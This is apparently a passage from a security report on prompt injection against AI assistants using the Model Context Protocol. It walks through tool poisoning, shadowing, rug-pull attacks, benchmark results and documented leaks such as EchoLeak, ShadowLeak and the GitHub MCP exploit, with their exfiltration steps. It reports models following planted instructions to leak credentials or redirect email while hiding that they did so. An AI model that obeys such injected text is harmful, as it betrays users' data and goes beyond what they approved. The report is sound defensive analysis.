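| Recommended | Announce changes to the list of tools | Let a person refuse calls; show which tools the model can use; show inputs before sending them; ask before sensitive operations; validate results before the model reads them; keep logs |
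| Left open | What a description contains; which inputs a tool asks for | How to combine the text of several tools; which servers may share a context; whether to tell the model who wrote what; how to ask for approval |

The binding requirements apply to servers, which is strange if a server may be hostile, because only an honest developer will sanitise a tool's output. The host can protect the user from a dishonest server, but the same precautions are only recommended for hosts.

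Human approval remains a recommendation, despite the stricter-sounding statement on the specification's front page that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so by the document's own rule the sentence is not a formal requirement. The front page also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and the November 2025 revision kept that sentence (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

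Mohiuddin goes further, claiming that the MCP specification has no normative security requirements. The claim appears in an individual draft, with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is overstated, since the table lists servers' duties, but the specification does have almost no such requirements for how hosts handle tools' text.

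A later version of the Model Context Protocol specification added a warning that hosts should consider descriptions of a tool's behaviour untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This helps with a server nobody has checked, but does nothing about a stranger's invitation that arrives in a trusted calendar's results. It also leaves each host to decide which servers to trust and how to treat the rest.

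### The security case for a common protocol

A shared protocol also helps security, most clearly in how services check who is connecting. Under the 2023 plugin system, each developer set up a login separately, and Salt Security found similar mistakes in several plugins. With MCP, reviewers can examine one set of rules, and any correction applies to every company that follows them. The shared documents also cover risks that a developer may never have considered. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), for example, explains why the protocol forbids "token passthrough". A token is a credential that a service issues for a particular purpose. In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it to another service. This can bypass usage limits and make it hard to tell afterwards which client did what.

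In November 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves to servers, and all the adopters could make the same change. Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles* later stated that there should be one way to solve a problem in MCP. Improvements to shared SDKs can spread in the same way, but flaws in the shared code spread just as widely.

In May 2025, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported that developers were adopting MCP's login standards inconsistently, that OAuth was optional, and that improvised alternatives were appearing. The protocol's November 2025 revision still recommended but did not require the shared authorization framework for connections over HTTP, and it advised against using the framework for local connections (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

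Microsoft also planned to route all messages between MCP clients and servers through a Windows proxy, an intermediary program that could apply the same policies to every server and record what agents did for the user. Users would have to approve each combination of client and tool. To get a server into the Windows registry of MCP servers, a developer would have to sign its code, declare the privileges it needed, and submit it to security testing. Such a proxy would be much harder to build if every assistant and service had its own message format.

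Another planned rule barred a server from changing its tool definitions while running. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, by contrast, updated each tool automatically whenever the server's developer changed it, which Microsoft advertised as a way to avoid errors from outdated tools. Automatic updates save businesses work, but they also let a developer replace a harmless description with a hostile one after a customer has approved the tool. The two Microsoft products had different policies on tool changes even though both conformed to MCP.

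Microsoft expected its Windows requirements to prevent classes of attack such as tool poisoning. Signed code and fixed definitions would stop a developer from quietly changing an approved tool, but a description that was malicious from the start would get through unless testing caught it. The proxy also has less information than the model. It can detect an agent's call to the calendar tool and check that the user approved that connection, but, like the host, it cannot determine whose text prompted the call. Microsoft listed "prompt isolation" as future work.

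## 2025 to 2026: experiments in which one tool influences another

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) appeared on 1 April, six days after OpenAI announced support for MCP. It describes two experiments on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In both, a tool for adding two numbers led the assistant to do something unrelated to arithmetic.

### A tool that adds two numbers

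In the first experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a hostile MCP server that offered the adding tool. Besides the two numbers, the tool took a third input, apparently a note. The tool's description included instructions for the model to copy two files from the user's computer into that note without mentioning it. One file contained credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other was an SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, the model read both files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor showed the user a dialog to approve the call, but the dialog hid most of the third input, including the key.

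Invariant Labs called this tool poisoning. The hostile text enters the context when the host loads the server's list of tools, before the user has asked for anything. The model then treats the text as part of the tool's instructions.

The second experiment used two servers. A trusted one offered a tool for sending email, and a hostile one offered another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule that the email tool had to send every message to an address the attacker controlled. Although the adding tool never ran, the model followed this rule when the user asked Cursor to send an email. It called the trusted email tool with the attacker's address, even if the user had named someone else.

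Invariant Labs called this tool shadowing. The email server worked correctly and received a valid request. In the model's output, the changed recipient appeared only in the inputs of the call, so the user had to read them to notice it. In the earlier flight and calendar example, the flight company's description could include a rule that every calendar event needs an extra guest, and the flight tool would not appear in the record of calls.

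These were demonstrations on one product, with no count of attempts or failures. Invariant Labs wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier were susceptible too, but the report has no experiments on their products. Invariant Labs also made security software for agents, and ten days after the report it launched a scanner for poisoned and changed descriptions, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

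### Descriptions that change after approval

A user who reads every tool description before linking a server is still exposed, because the server can change a description later. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull. The new description replaces the old one in the context, and if the host does not ask for approval again, the model follows text that the user has had no chance to check. An attacker could combine this with shadowing, so that a tool the user approved months ago starts to redirect email without ever running.

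According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol gives clients no way to check whether a tool has changed since its approval. Both the catalogue and Invariant Labs recommend that clients store a hash of each approved definition, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The host would recompute the hash each time it loads the definition, and ask the user to approve the tool again if the hash has changed. This would not detect new code on a remote server, so a tool with an unchanged definition could still begin to return hostile results.

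*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trick in LangChain, a framework for building agents. A LangChain tool can load its description from the developer's server when the program starts. One of the researchers' test tools supposedly tidied up addresses for searches on Yelp, the restaurant guide. Agents usually ignored the tool when it used the mild description in its code, but they called it just before the Yelp tool when it used a more insistent description fetched at startup. A reviewer of the code would have seen only the mild description.

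### Hostile text in a tool's result

A tool's result can also lead the model to call another company's tool, as Rehberger's web page did with the Expedia plugin in 2023. Unlike a description, a result enters the context only after the user has made a request and the first tool has run. That tool's developer may be honest, like the calendar company that passes on a stranger's invitation.

The difference in timing affects which attacks work. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions. The researchers tested them on Qwen3-8b, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, on and off. The borrowed texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning on and 0.0% with it off. Descriptions that the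 researchers wrote for the purpose succeeded in 41.8% and 14%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation, though they did not test it separately. A tool's result is the newest text in the context, so the model can act immediately on a simple instruction in it. A tool's description appears among many others before the user has asked for anything, so it must also specify when the model should act. Whatever the cause, a model that does well on a test of hostile results may still do badly with hostile descriptions.

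### How often models follow a poisoned description

MCPTox was the first large test of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues built it from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They report 1,348 test cases, although their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497. Each case adds one poisoned tool to a server's real tools and pairs it with an ordinary request. The researchers used language models to help write the cases and checked by hand that the server's real tools could carry out each attack. They tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 settings.

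MCPTox counted an attack as a success if the model wrote a call to one of the server's legitimate tools that would carry out the hostile action. A call to the poisoned tool itself counted as a failure, so the poisoned tool never ran in any successful attack. The attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged 36.5% across the 20 settings.

| What the poisoned description does | Average success rate |
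|---|---|
| Offers the function the user wants, but sends the model to a different tool | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background check that must come before some other action | 26.7% |
| Changes an input in a call the user did want | 46.7% |

The last row shows the attack from Invariant Labs' email experiment. Wang and colleagues think this attack worked best because the call still matches the user's request and only one value is wrong.

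The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model. That result is now dated, as are those for Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%), GPT-4o-mini (61.8%) and the older GPT-3.5-turbo (14.9%). Among models released in 2025, the rate was 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest average was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b without reasoning.

The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the hostile text. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to recognise harmful content, whereas these attacks consist of ordinary calls to trusted tools.

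In 18.9% of the failures the model called the poisoned tool, which the researchers regard as dangerous in itself. That is true when the tool is presented as a background check, but if the user asks for the time and the poisoned tool is described as telling the time, calling it is normal behavior. It is unclear what share of these calls the hostile text caused.

The researchers repeated the test with two stock phrases that attackers use to make an instruction seem urgent. On average, the phrases raised success rates by only 2.0% and 2.6%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the success rate of attacks that changed an input fell from 47.7% to 6.4% with one phrase and rose to 53.7% with the other. Perhaps its training had included the phrase that lowered the rate. Testing with only one wording could have made the model look either fairly safe or quite unsafe.

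### Tools that offer to help

A tool description can be hostile without containing an order. Li and colleagues studied tools that offer a plausible service to another tool, so that the model chooses to call them. They called the resulting attacks cross-tool harvesting, which means collecting data that belongs to another tool's task, and polluting, which means altering what the other tool receives or returns.

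One of their targets was a Yahoo financial news tool that needs a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, rather than its name. The researchers added a tool described as converting names into tickers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, could already supply the tickers and had used the news tool correctly without help, but the agent called the converter first once it was available. Whoever runs the converter then learns which companies the user is interested in and can return the wrong ticker. In one test run, a question about Netflix led the agent to search for Nike.

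A tool can harvest data through the inputs it requests. Another test tool was described as checking the location in a search for the nearest airport. It requested the place the user had typed in and the user's current address, supposedly to compare the two. If the address was in the context, the model supplied it. A tool can pollute another tool's results by running after it. One that was described as validating financial data raised the share prices by 10% and passed them on.

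In these attacks, the hostile tool returns only data, with no instructions for a filter to find. When Li and colleagues added a prompt injection detector, it classified most of the polluting tools' outputs as safe.

To measure the problem, the researchers built Chord, a program that attacks tools automatically. They collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, a similar framework, and tested the 66 they could set up without paying or building a complicated environment. For each target, Chord had GPT-4o write one hostile tool meant to run just before it and another meant to run just after. Chord then tested each hostile tool on five different requests and rewrote the tool's description if the attack worked on fewer than three.

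| Result | Tools affected, of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the hostile tool just before or after the target | 50 |
| The hostile tool also received data from the target's task | 48 |
| The hostile tool also altered the target's input or output | 45 |

The paper's figures for these results, 75%, 72% and 68%, are all shares of the 66 tools, although it describes the last two as shares of the tools that Chord had already hijacked. Of the 50 hijacked tools, 96% also lost data and 90% had data altered.

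A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack worked in at least one of five rounds. This is a low threshold, since an attack that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of meeting it (1 − 0.8⁵). The threshold hardly matters for getting the agent to call the hostile tool, because the median success rate was 100% when that tool was placed before its target. It matters more for polluting, where success rates were lower. When Li and colleagues later counted every attempt on ten of the hijacked tools, the hostile tool altered data in 17.65% of attempts when placed before its target and 40.74% when placed after it.

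The agents ran on LangChain and LlamaIndex, and no person approved their tool calls. Li and colleagues say the attacks also work through MCP. They did not measure this, but it is likely, since an MCP host chooses tools by their descriptions in the same way.

They also tested two tools that do the same job, a standard Google search tool and one whose description advertised fast answers. The Qwen2.5 model chose the second tool for all 30 queries. This resembles the 2023 attempt to send all travel questions to the Expedia plugin, and a developer could do it to win customers without meaning to harm the user.

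### The same attacks on different assistants

MCPTox tested models outside a finished assistant. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested three hosts, and its February 2026 revision covers newer models. The hosts were Anthropic's Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with automatic model selection. The OpenAI host was apparently the Agents SDK, the developer toolkit the paper cites, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT.

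The researchers built five MCP servers and ran each of 17 kinds of attack 15 times on every host where it applied. An attack succeeded if it broke one of their formal rules for a secure MCP system. It counted as refused if the host or model detected and rejected it, and as an execution error if it failed for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file. The table shows numbers of runs, converted from the researchers' percentages.

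| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Description changed after approval | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Tool shadowing | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Hostile text in a result or other content | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Tool poisoning succeeded every time on all three hosts, as did attacks in which a hostile tool imitated the name of a legitimate one. The researchers tried two add-on defences, but tool poisoning still succeeded 15 out of 15 times on Claude Desktop and Cursor.

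The hosts differ most on shadowing. Claude Desktop refused 12 of the 15 attempts, Cursor refused 14, and the OpenAI host refused 7; the rest succeeded. With so few runs, the difference between Claude Desktop and Cursor could easily be due to chance, but the difference between Cursor and the OpenAI host probably is not.

The zero in the last row is misleading because the OpenAI host did not refuse any of those attempts either. By the researchers' definitions, all 15 were execution errors, so they provide no evidence about whether GPT-4.1 can resist hostile text once it reads it. Claude Desktop refused only 2 attempts in that row, and Cursor refused none.

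In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared more hosts on fewer attacks. In November 2025 they connected a poisoned server of their own to seven hosts: Claude Desktop; Cursor; the coding assistants Cline, Continue, Claude Code and Gemini CLI; and Langflow, a tool for building agents. The four attacks were meant to copy private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a program. The researchers rated each of the 28 combinations as safe if the host prevented the attack, partial if it let the attack through with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it let the attack through undetected. They did not give success rates.

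They rated 16 combinations safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe ratings were for Cursor and one was for Cline. The file-copying attack was nearly the same as the one Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier, and Cursor still sent the files without a warning.

The logging attack shows how one tool can monitor the use of all the others. The tool's description included a claim of priority over every other server and an instruction to run it before any other tool. It also included an instruction to give it the name of the tool about to run and the user's words that had led to the call. Cursor followed these instructions, so the hostile tool recorded everything the user did with other companies' tools. Cline, Continue, Claude Code and Gemini CLI ignored the claim of priority. Claude Desktop did not run the logging tool automatically but could still run it if prompted, and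 Langflow sometimes acted on the claim.

Some of the safe ratings had little to do with security. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a text terminal that cannot display such links. Other hosts passed because the model refused. Five of the seven hosts did not check descriptions before giving them to the model, and the other two checked them only partly.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, since the same model gave different results in different hosts. Their evidence is weak. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their ratings differed somewhat. But Gemini CLI ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow ran an older Claude model, and Cursor, the clear outlier, chose among several models. Cursor's poor result could therefore come from its software, its models or both.

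The two comparisons also seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues found that tool poisoning always worked on Claude Desktop, while Huang and colleagues rated Claude Desktop safe against three of their four attacks and partly safe against the other. One likely reason is that they used different attacks and definitions of success. A poisoned description can break a formal rule without getting the model to hand over a private key. They also tested different versions of the model. Neither result is a general score for Claude Desktop, so either paper alone would have given a buyer the wrong impression.

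### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

Wang and colleagues report that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including hostile ones. The Qwen3 results test this claim best because they compare models of the same family. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
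|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with size. The 14-billion-parameter model was the least vulnerable of the four, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter model.

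Across companies, the pattern is weaker still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more capable than GPT-4o-mini but had a much lower rate. Differences in training could easily outweigh differences in ability. The less capable GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B also had low rates, but probably in part because they often fail to carry out complicated instructions of any kind, so their low rates are not evidence of good security.

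Li and colleagues also reported in their discussion, without giving figures, that models with stronger reasoning were usually easier to attack because they could infer how the hostile tool related to its target. This fits their method, which depends on the model connecting a ticker converter with a tool that needs tickers. The attack might fail on a weaker model that misses the connection.

More capable models can also learn to refuse attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 80% of the shadowing attempts in MCPSecBench, while every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap does not measure progress, but it is evidence that more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable.

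### From a test to an ordinary user

For tool poisoning to harm someone, the user has to link a hostile server, the model has to follow its description, and the host and the user both have to let the call through. MCPTox measures only how often the model follows the description. Suppose one user in 1,000 links a hostile server, the model follows the description 36.5% of the time, and approval dialogs and other checks stop half of the resulting calls. Then about 18 users in 100,000 would be harmed (0.001 × 0.365 × 0.5). The rates for linking a server and stopping a call are invented for illustration, because none of the studies measured them.

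In each study the researchers installed the hostile tools themselves, so they did not have to get past a vendor's review or persuade anyone to link a server. The tests of hosts included approval dialogs, but Huang and colleagues assumed a user who tends to approve calls without reading them closely. A careful user might spot the wrong address on an email, though this is harder when the dialog hides part of the text. In Claude Desktop and Cline, the user had to scroll sideways to read long inputs in full.

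Evidence about servers in circulation is limited. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and others that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. This figure counts suspicious servers, not attacks on users, and may include harmless servers, since Li and colleagues found that popular, legitimate tools also use emphatic language about when the model should call them.

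Reports of individual vulnerabilities do not give a rate either. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists five published flaws in MCP software. In one, hostile text led a server from the software company Kong to make requests that its user had not intended. Each report covers a single product, and none includes a test of the same attack on another company's server.

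The tests may also understate the danger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune their attacks to defeat any particular defence, as a determined attacker would. A poisoned description stays in the context for every request the user makes. If a model follows it 5% of the time, and each request is an independent chance, the probability that it does so at least once in 20 requests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real requests are not fully independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a low rate in a test of single requests can understate the risk over many requests.

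## 2025 to 2026: data leaks demonstrated in deployed assistants

In the tool poisoning experiments, the attacker first had to get a malicious tool added to the assistant. From 2025 onwards, researchers also showed leaks in released products where none of the tools were malicious. In these cases, the attacker only had to put text where the assistant would read it, usually in an email or a calendar invitation.

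### Three ingredients

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions into the context. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails, though the attacker may still do other damage, such as deleting meetings.

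The 2023 attacks on ChatGPT plugins showed that an assistant can leak private text by opening a web page or displaying an image, because the requested address can contain that text. A link can leak text the same way if the user clicks it.

Tools that are harmless separately can expose private data when combined. Suppose a user links one tool that searches private notes, another that reads product reviews, and a third that submits forms to websites. A hostile review could lead the model to search the notes and submit them to the attacker's site. The attack needs all three tools, so a reviewer who examined every tool and every pair would find nothing wrong.

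A host would not have to test each of the 120 possible groups of three among ten tools (10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6). It could label each tool with the ingredients it supplies and check whether the user's whole collection covers all three. However, most useful collections do. A mailbox supplies two, since it holds private messages and strangers can write to it. If the mail tool can also send messages, it supplies the third.

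Willison listed 14 products in which he had seen this kind of theft demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Claude's iPhone app. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. He argued that vendors cannot do this once users mix tools themselves, which MCP encourages. This is slightly overstated, because the host still sends every call and could refuse some. But a vendor can change how its own product displays images much more easily than it can restrict another company's tool that is designed to send data.

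### Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email and an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching the mail and files they can open. Aim Labs, a security research group, found a way to extract that material in January 2025 and called it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' report:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions read like ordinary business requests to a person. Microsoft's detector for prompt injections lets it through.
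2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes sensitive text into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter normally removes outside links, but it misses this one because of an unusual notation.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the address leads to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.
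5. The Teams service fetches the attacker's address, and the private text arrives with the request.

The email also asked Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Security people call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything from the attacker. The victim still has to use the assistant, as in nearly all the cases below.

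Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 on the industry's ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in production, but Rehberger's 2023 demonstration with WebPilot and Zapier is an obvious earlier candidate. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the same product EchoLeak targeted, in which a phishing email led Copilot to retrieve data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

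### ChatGPT: one exit closes and another opens

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. It has a built-in web browser, and users can link it to Gmail. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that uses both features. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions in tiny or white text. When the user asks for research on the day's emails, the agent reads this message along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It then follows the attacker's instructions, taking an employee's name and address from the genuine email and opening a URL that contains them.

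This took several attempts. The agent refused direct requests, and it searched online for a suspicious address instead of opening it. Once the researchers got it to open the address, it sometimes left out the personal data. It included the data after the email asked for it in encoded form, which it presented as a security measure. Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version "in repeated tests", but not how many tests it ran. MCPTox did not include this kind of tuning against a particular defence, which Radware's attack needed to succeed.

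The request in EchoLeak left from the employee's browser, where an employer's security software might detect it, but in ShadowLeak it left from OpenAI's servers, which the employer could not monitor. Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

Another attack from the same summer used ChatGPT's image display, which Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in April 2023 as a way to leak data. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a user uploads a document with hidden text and asks for a summary. The hidden text instead makes ChatGPT search the user's linked Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and put them in an image's address. OpenAI had by then added a check on such addresses, which blocked the researchers' first attempt. They then hosted the image on Microsoft's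 Azure storage service, which ChatGPT accepted and where the image's owner could see a log of every request. As with EchoLeak, the approved list included a site through which an outsider could receive the data. Schneier, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a version in which the attacker shares the document to the victim's Drive, so the victim need not upload anything.

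Radware then demonstrated another attack, ZombieAgent. By then ChatGPT would open only addresses that it had received in full, so the model could no longer add a stolen name to one. According to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, the attacker supplied a separate ready-made address for each character, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. The name "Zvika Doe" took nine requests, counting the space. OpenAI's rule stopped the model from writing addresses but still let it choose which ones to open and in what order, which was enough to leak the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's report to September 2025 and the fix to mid-December.

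Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 2026) describes an attack on Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature with which employees build agents that work on a schedule. A ChatGPT link could contain instructions for the agent builder. If an employee clicked such a link, the builder created an agent, connected it to the mail, files and chat services that the employee had already authorised, and switched off its approval prompts. The agent could then take further orders from the attacker. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions within four days. The fix was probably quick because OpenAI could delete one link feature without changing how the model reads text. That kind of fix isn't available for instructions hidden in emails, because an assistant that summarises email has to read it.

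### Gemini: instructions that wait for a thank-you

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants with calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In one attack, they put instructions in the titles of two invitations. Gemini read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user later thanked it, Gemini opened a page in the phone's browser, with the titles of six of the user's meetings in the page's address. In other demonstrations, Gemini responded to a "thank you" by opening the windows of a flat, switching on a boiler or starting a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The attacks that opened apps worked only on Android.

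Delaying the attack until the user said thank you got around Gemini's separation of contexts. A central model planned the work and passed tasks to agents for mail, calendar, home appliances and so on. Each agent had a private context and could not start another agent, and only its output went back to the central model. The calendar agent's output included the invitation's title, so the hostile text entered the central model's context. It took effect at the user's next message, when the central model was free to start another agent. Separating contexts gives limited protection if agents can pass back free text that the next model may obey.

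The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, a setting the researchers believe most users have. They rated ten of their 14 attacks as high to critical risk, on a scale adapted from the car industry.

The researchers reported the work to Google in February 2025. Google described the techniques as "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had sent it videos of them, but it gave the matter high priority. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injections, and said it had deployed them to all users before publication. The researchers estimate that defences like these would reduce the likelihood of the attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely", but they based this on rescoring the attacks on their own scale, without new experiments.

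In January 2026, the security firm Miggo reported that attackers could still use calendar invitations to extract private data through Google's Gemini, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*.

### Claude Desktop: a bug report and a calendar event

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), one of the best-known cases, demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official MCP server with Claude Desktop as the host. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The researchers filed one that contained instructions and then, as the repository's owner, asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude followed the instructions in the issue, looked through the owner's private repositories, and published what it found in a pull request (a proposed change) that anyone could read. The pull request included the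 names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had created the repositories and the owner's details for the demonstration.

One server supplied all three of Willison's ingredients here. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The company expected the same result with any model or host, but tested only Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session and using its own security product to enforce the limit. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes another proposal, a filter that would show the agent only text from people who already have permission to change the code. The filter would also hide most bug reports written by outsiders, which are a large part of the reason for having public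 issues.

In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a page promoting a security project, Arora reports finding no response from GitHub to the disclosure. Arora also says that a user later reported the problem, and that this report lapsed without an official reply.

The other case involves Desktop Extensions, packages that install local MCP servers in Claude Desktop. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that uses a Google Calendar event containing malicious instructions. When a user who has both a calendar connector and an extension that can run commands asks Claude to "take care of it", Claude runs the attacker's program on the user's computer. The program runs with the user's full privileges, so it could also steal files, though LayerX did not present the attack as a data leak.

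LayerX published the flaw on 9 February 2026, when it was still unfixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic considered the attack outside its current threat model (the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand) because users configure the extensions and grant their permissions.

| Product | Entry point | Data reached | Way out | What the user did | Response |
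|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email | Mail and files the user could open | Image address, through a Teams service | Asked a work question | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | Email | An employee's name and address | Web address in the built-in browser | Asked for research on the day's emails | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
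| Gemini on Android | Titles of two calendar invitations | Titles of six meetings | Web address in the phone's browser | Asked about events, then thanked Gemini | Google added several defences before publication |
| Claude Desktop with extensions | Calendar event | Potentially any file the user could open | None shown, but the attacker's program could send data | Asked Claude to "take care of it" | Anthropic declined to fix it |
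| GitHub's MCP server in Claude Desktop | Public issue | Private repositories | Public pull request | Asked about open issues and allowed the calls | No known fix or reply from GitHub |

### How many tools each attack needed

Only the attack on Claude's extensions needed two separately connected tools. The GitHub attack needed one, as did ShadowLeak, which used the Gmail connector and the browser that came with ChatGPT. EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar leak needed no third-party tools, because Microsoft and Google supplied the mailbox or calendar themselves and the data left through an ordinary display or browser function.

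These five cases are therefore good evidence of a gap that the vendors share, though it is slightly different from the one the tool poisoning experiments exposed. In each case, a stranger's text influenced what the assistant did with its user's access, but no toolmaker stole from another. The Claude extensions case comes closest to such a theft, because text from the calendar led the model to use a different tool. However, the calendar connector itself was not malicious, and neither was the mailbox in EchoLeak.

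A boundary around each MCP server would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because the hostile issue, the private code and the pull request were all accessible through the same server. A boundary between the Gmail connector and the browser could have stopped ShadowLeak, but it could also have stopped Deep Research from looking up a company named in an email, which is the sort of thing people use it for. Attempts to control such data flows more selectively began in 2024.

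These cases don't show which vendors are more secure, because different teams attacked different products in different months, and each kept going until something worked. The work Zenity Labs presented in August 2025 is a little more comparable. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025) reports that a single team took over agents from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. That supports the claim that the weakness is common, but not that it is equally severe everywhere.

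### Permission and approval fatigue

Anthropic's answer to LayerX has some merit. A local extension is a program, and a user who installs a program normally accepts that it can do whatever the user can. Users also choose whether to link a calendar to a tool that runs commands. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) found security professionals divided over whether vendors must ship locked-down products or customers must configure them safely.

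The argument is weaker for the people Anthropic offered the extensions to. Installation had required developer tools, and Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions* promised to make it "as simple as clicking a button". On a help page, Anthropic compares the extensions to browser extensions and directs users to a list of tools it has reviewed. But LayerX points out that browser extensions run in a sandbox, which limits what they can access, while Anthropic's extensions do not. A user who relied on the comparison would have underestimated the risk. Users also approve each tool separately. Someone who approves a calendar connector and later a command runner has not agreed to let calendar events run commands, let alone events written by a stranger.

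Users can still refuse a call when the assistant asks to make it. In the GitHub case, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation of each call by default, and an attentive owner might have wondered why a question about a public repository required reading private ones. But Invariant Labs said that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass added that checking every call becomes a burden when an agent makes many of them, and that a confirmation protects only someone who reads all the details. This problem, known as approval fatigue, is plausible, but neither Invariant Labs nor DevClass measured how many users choose "Always Allow" or what share of hostile calls users approve.

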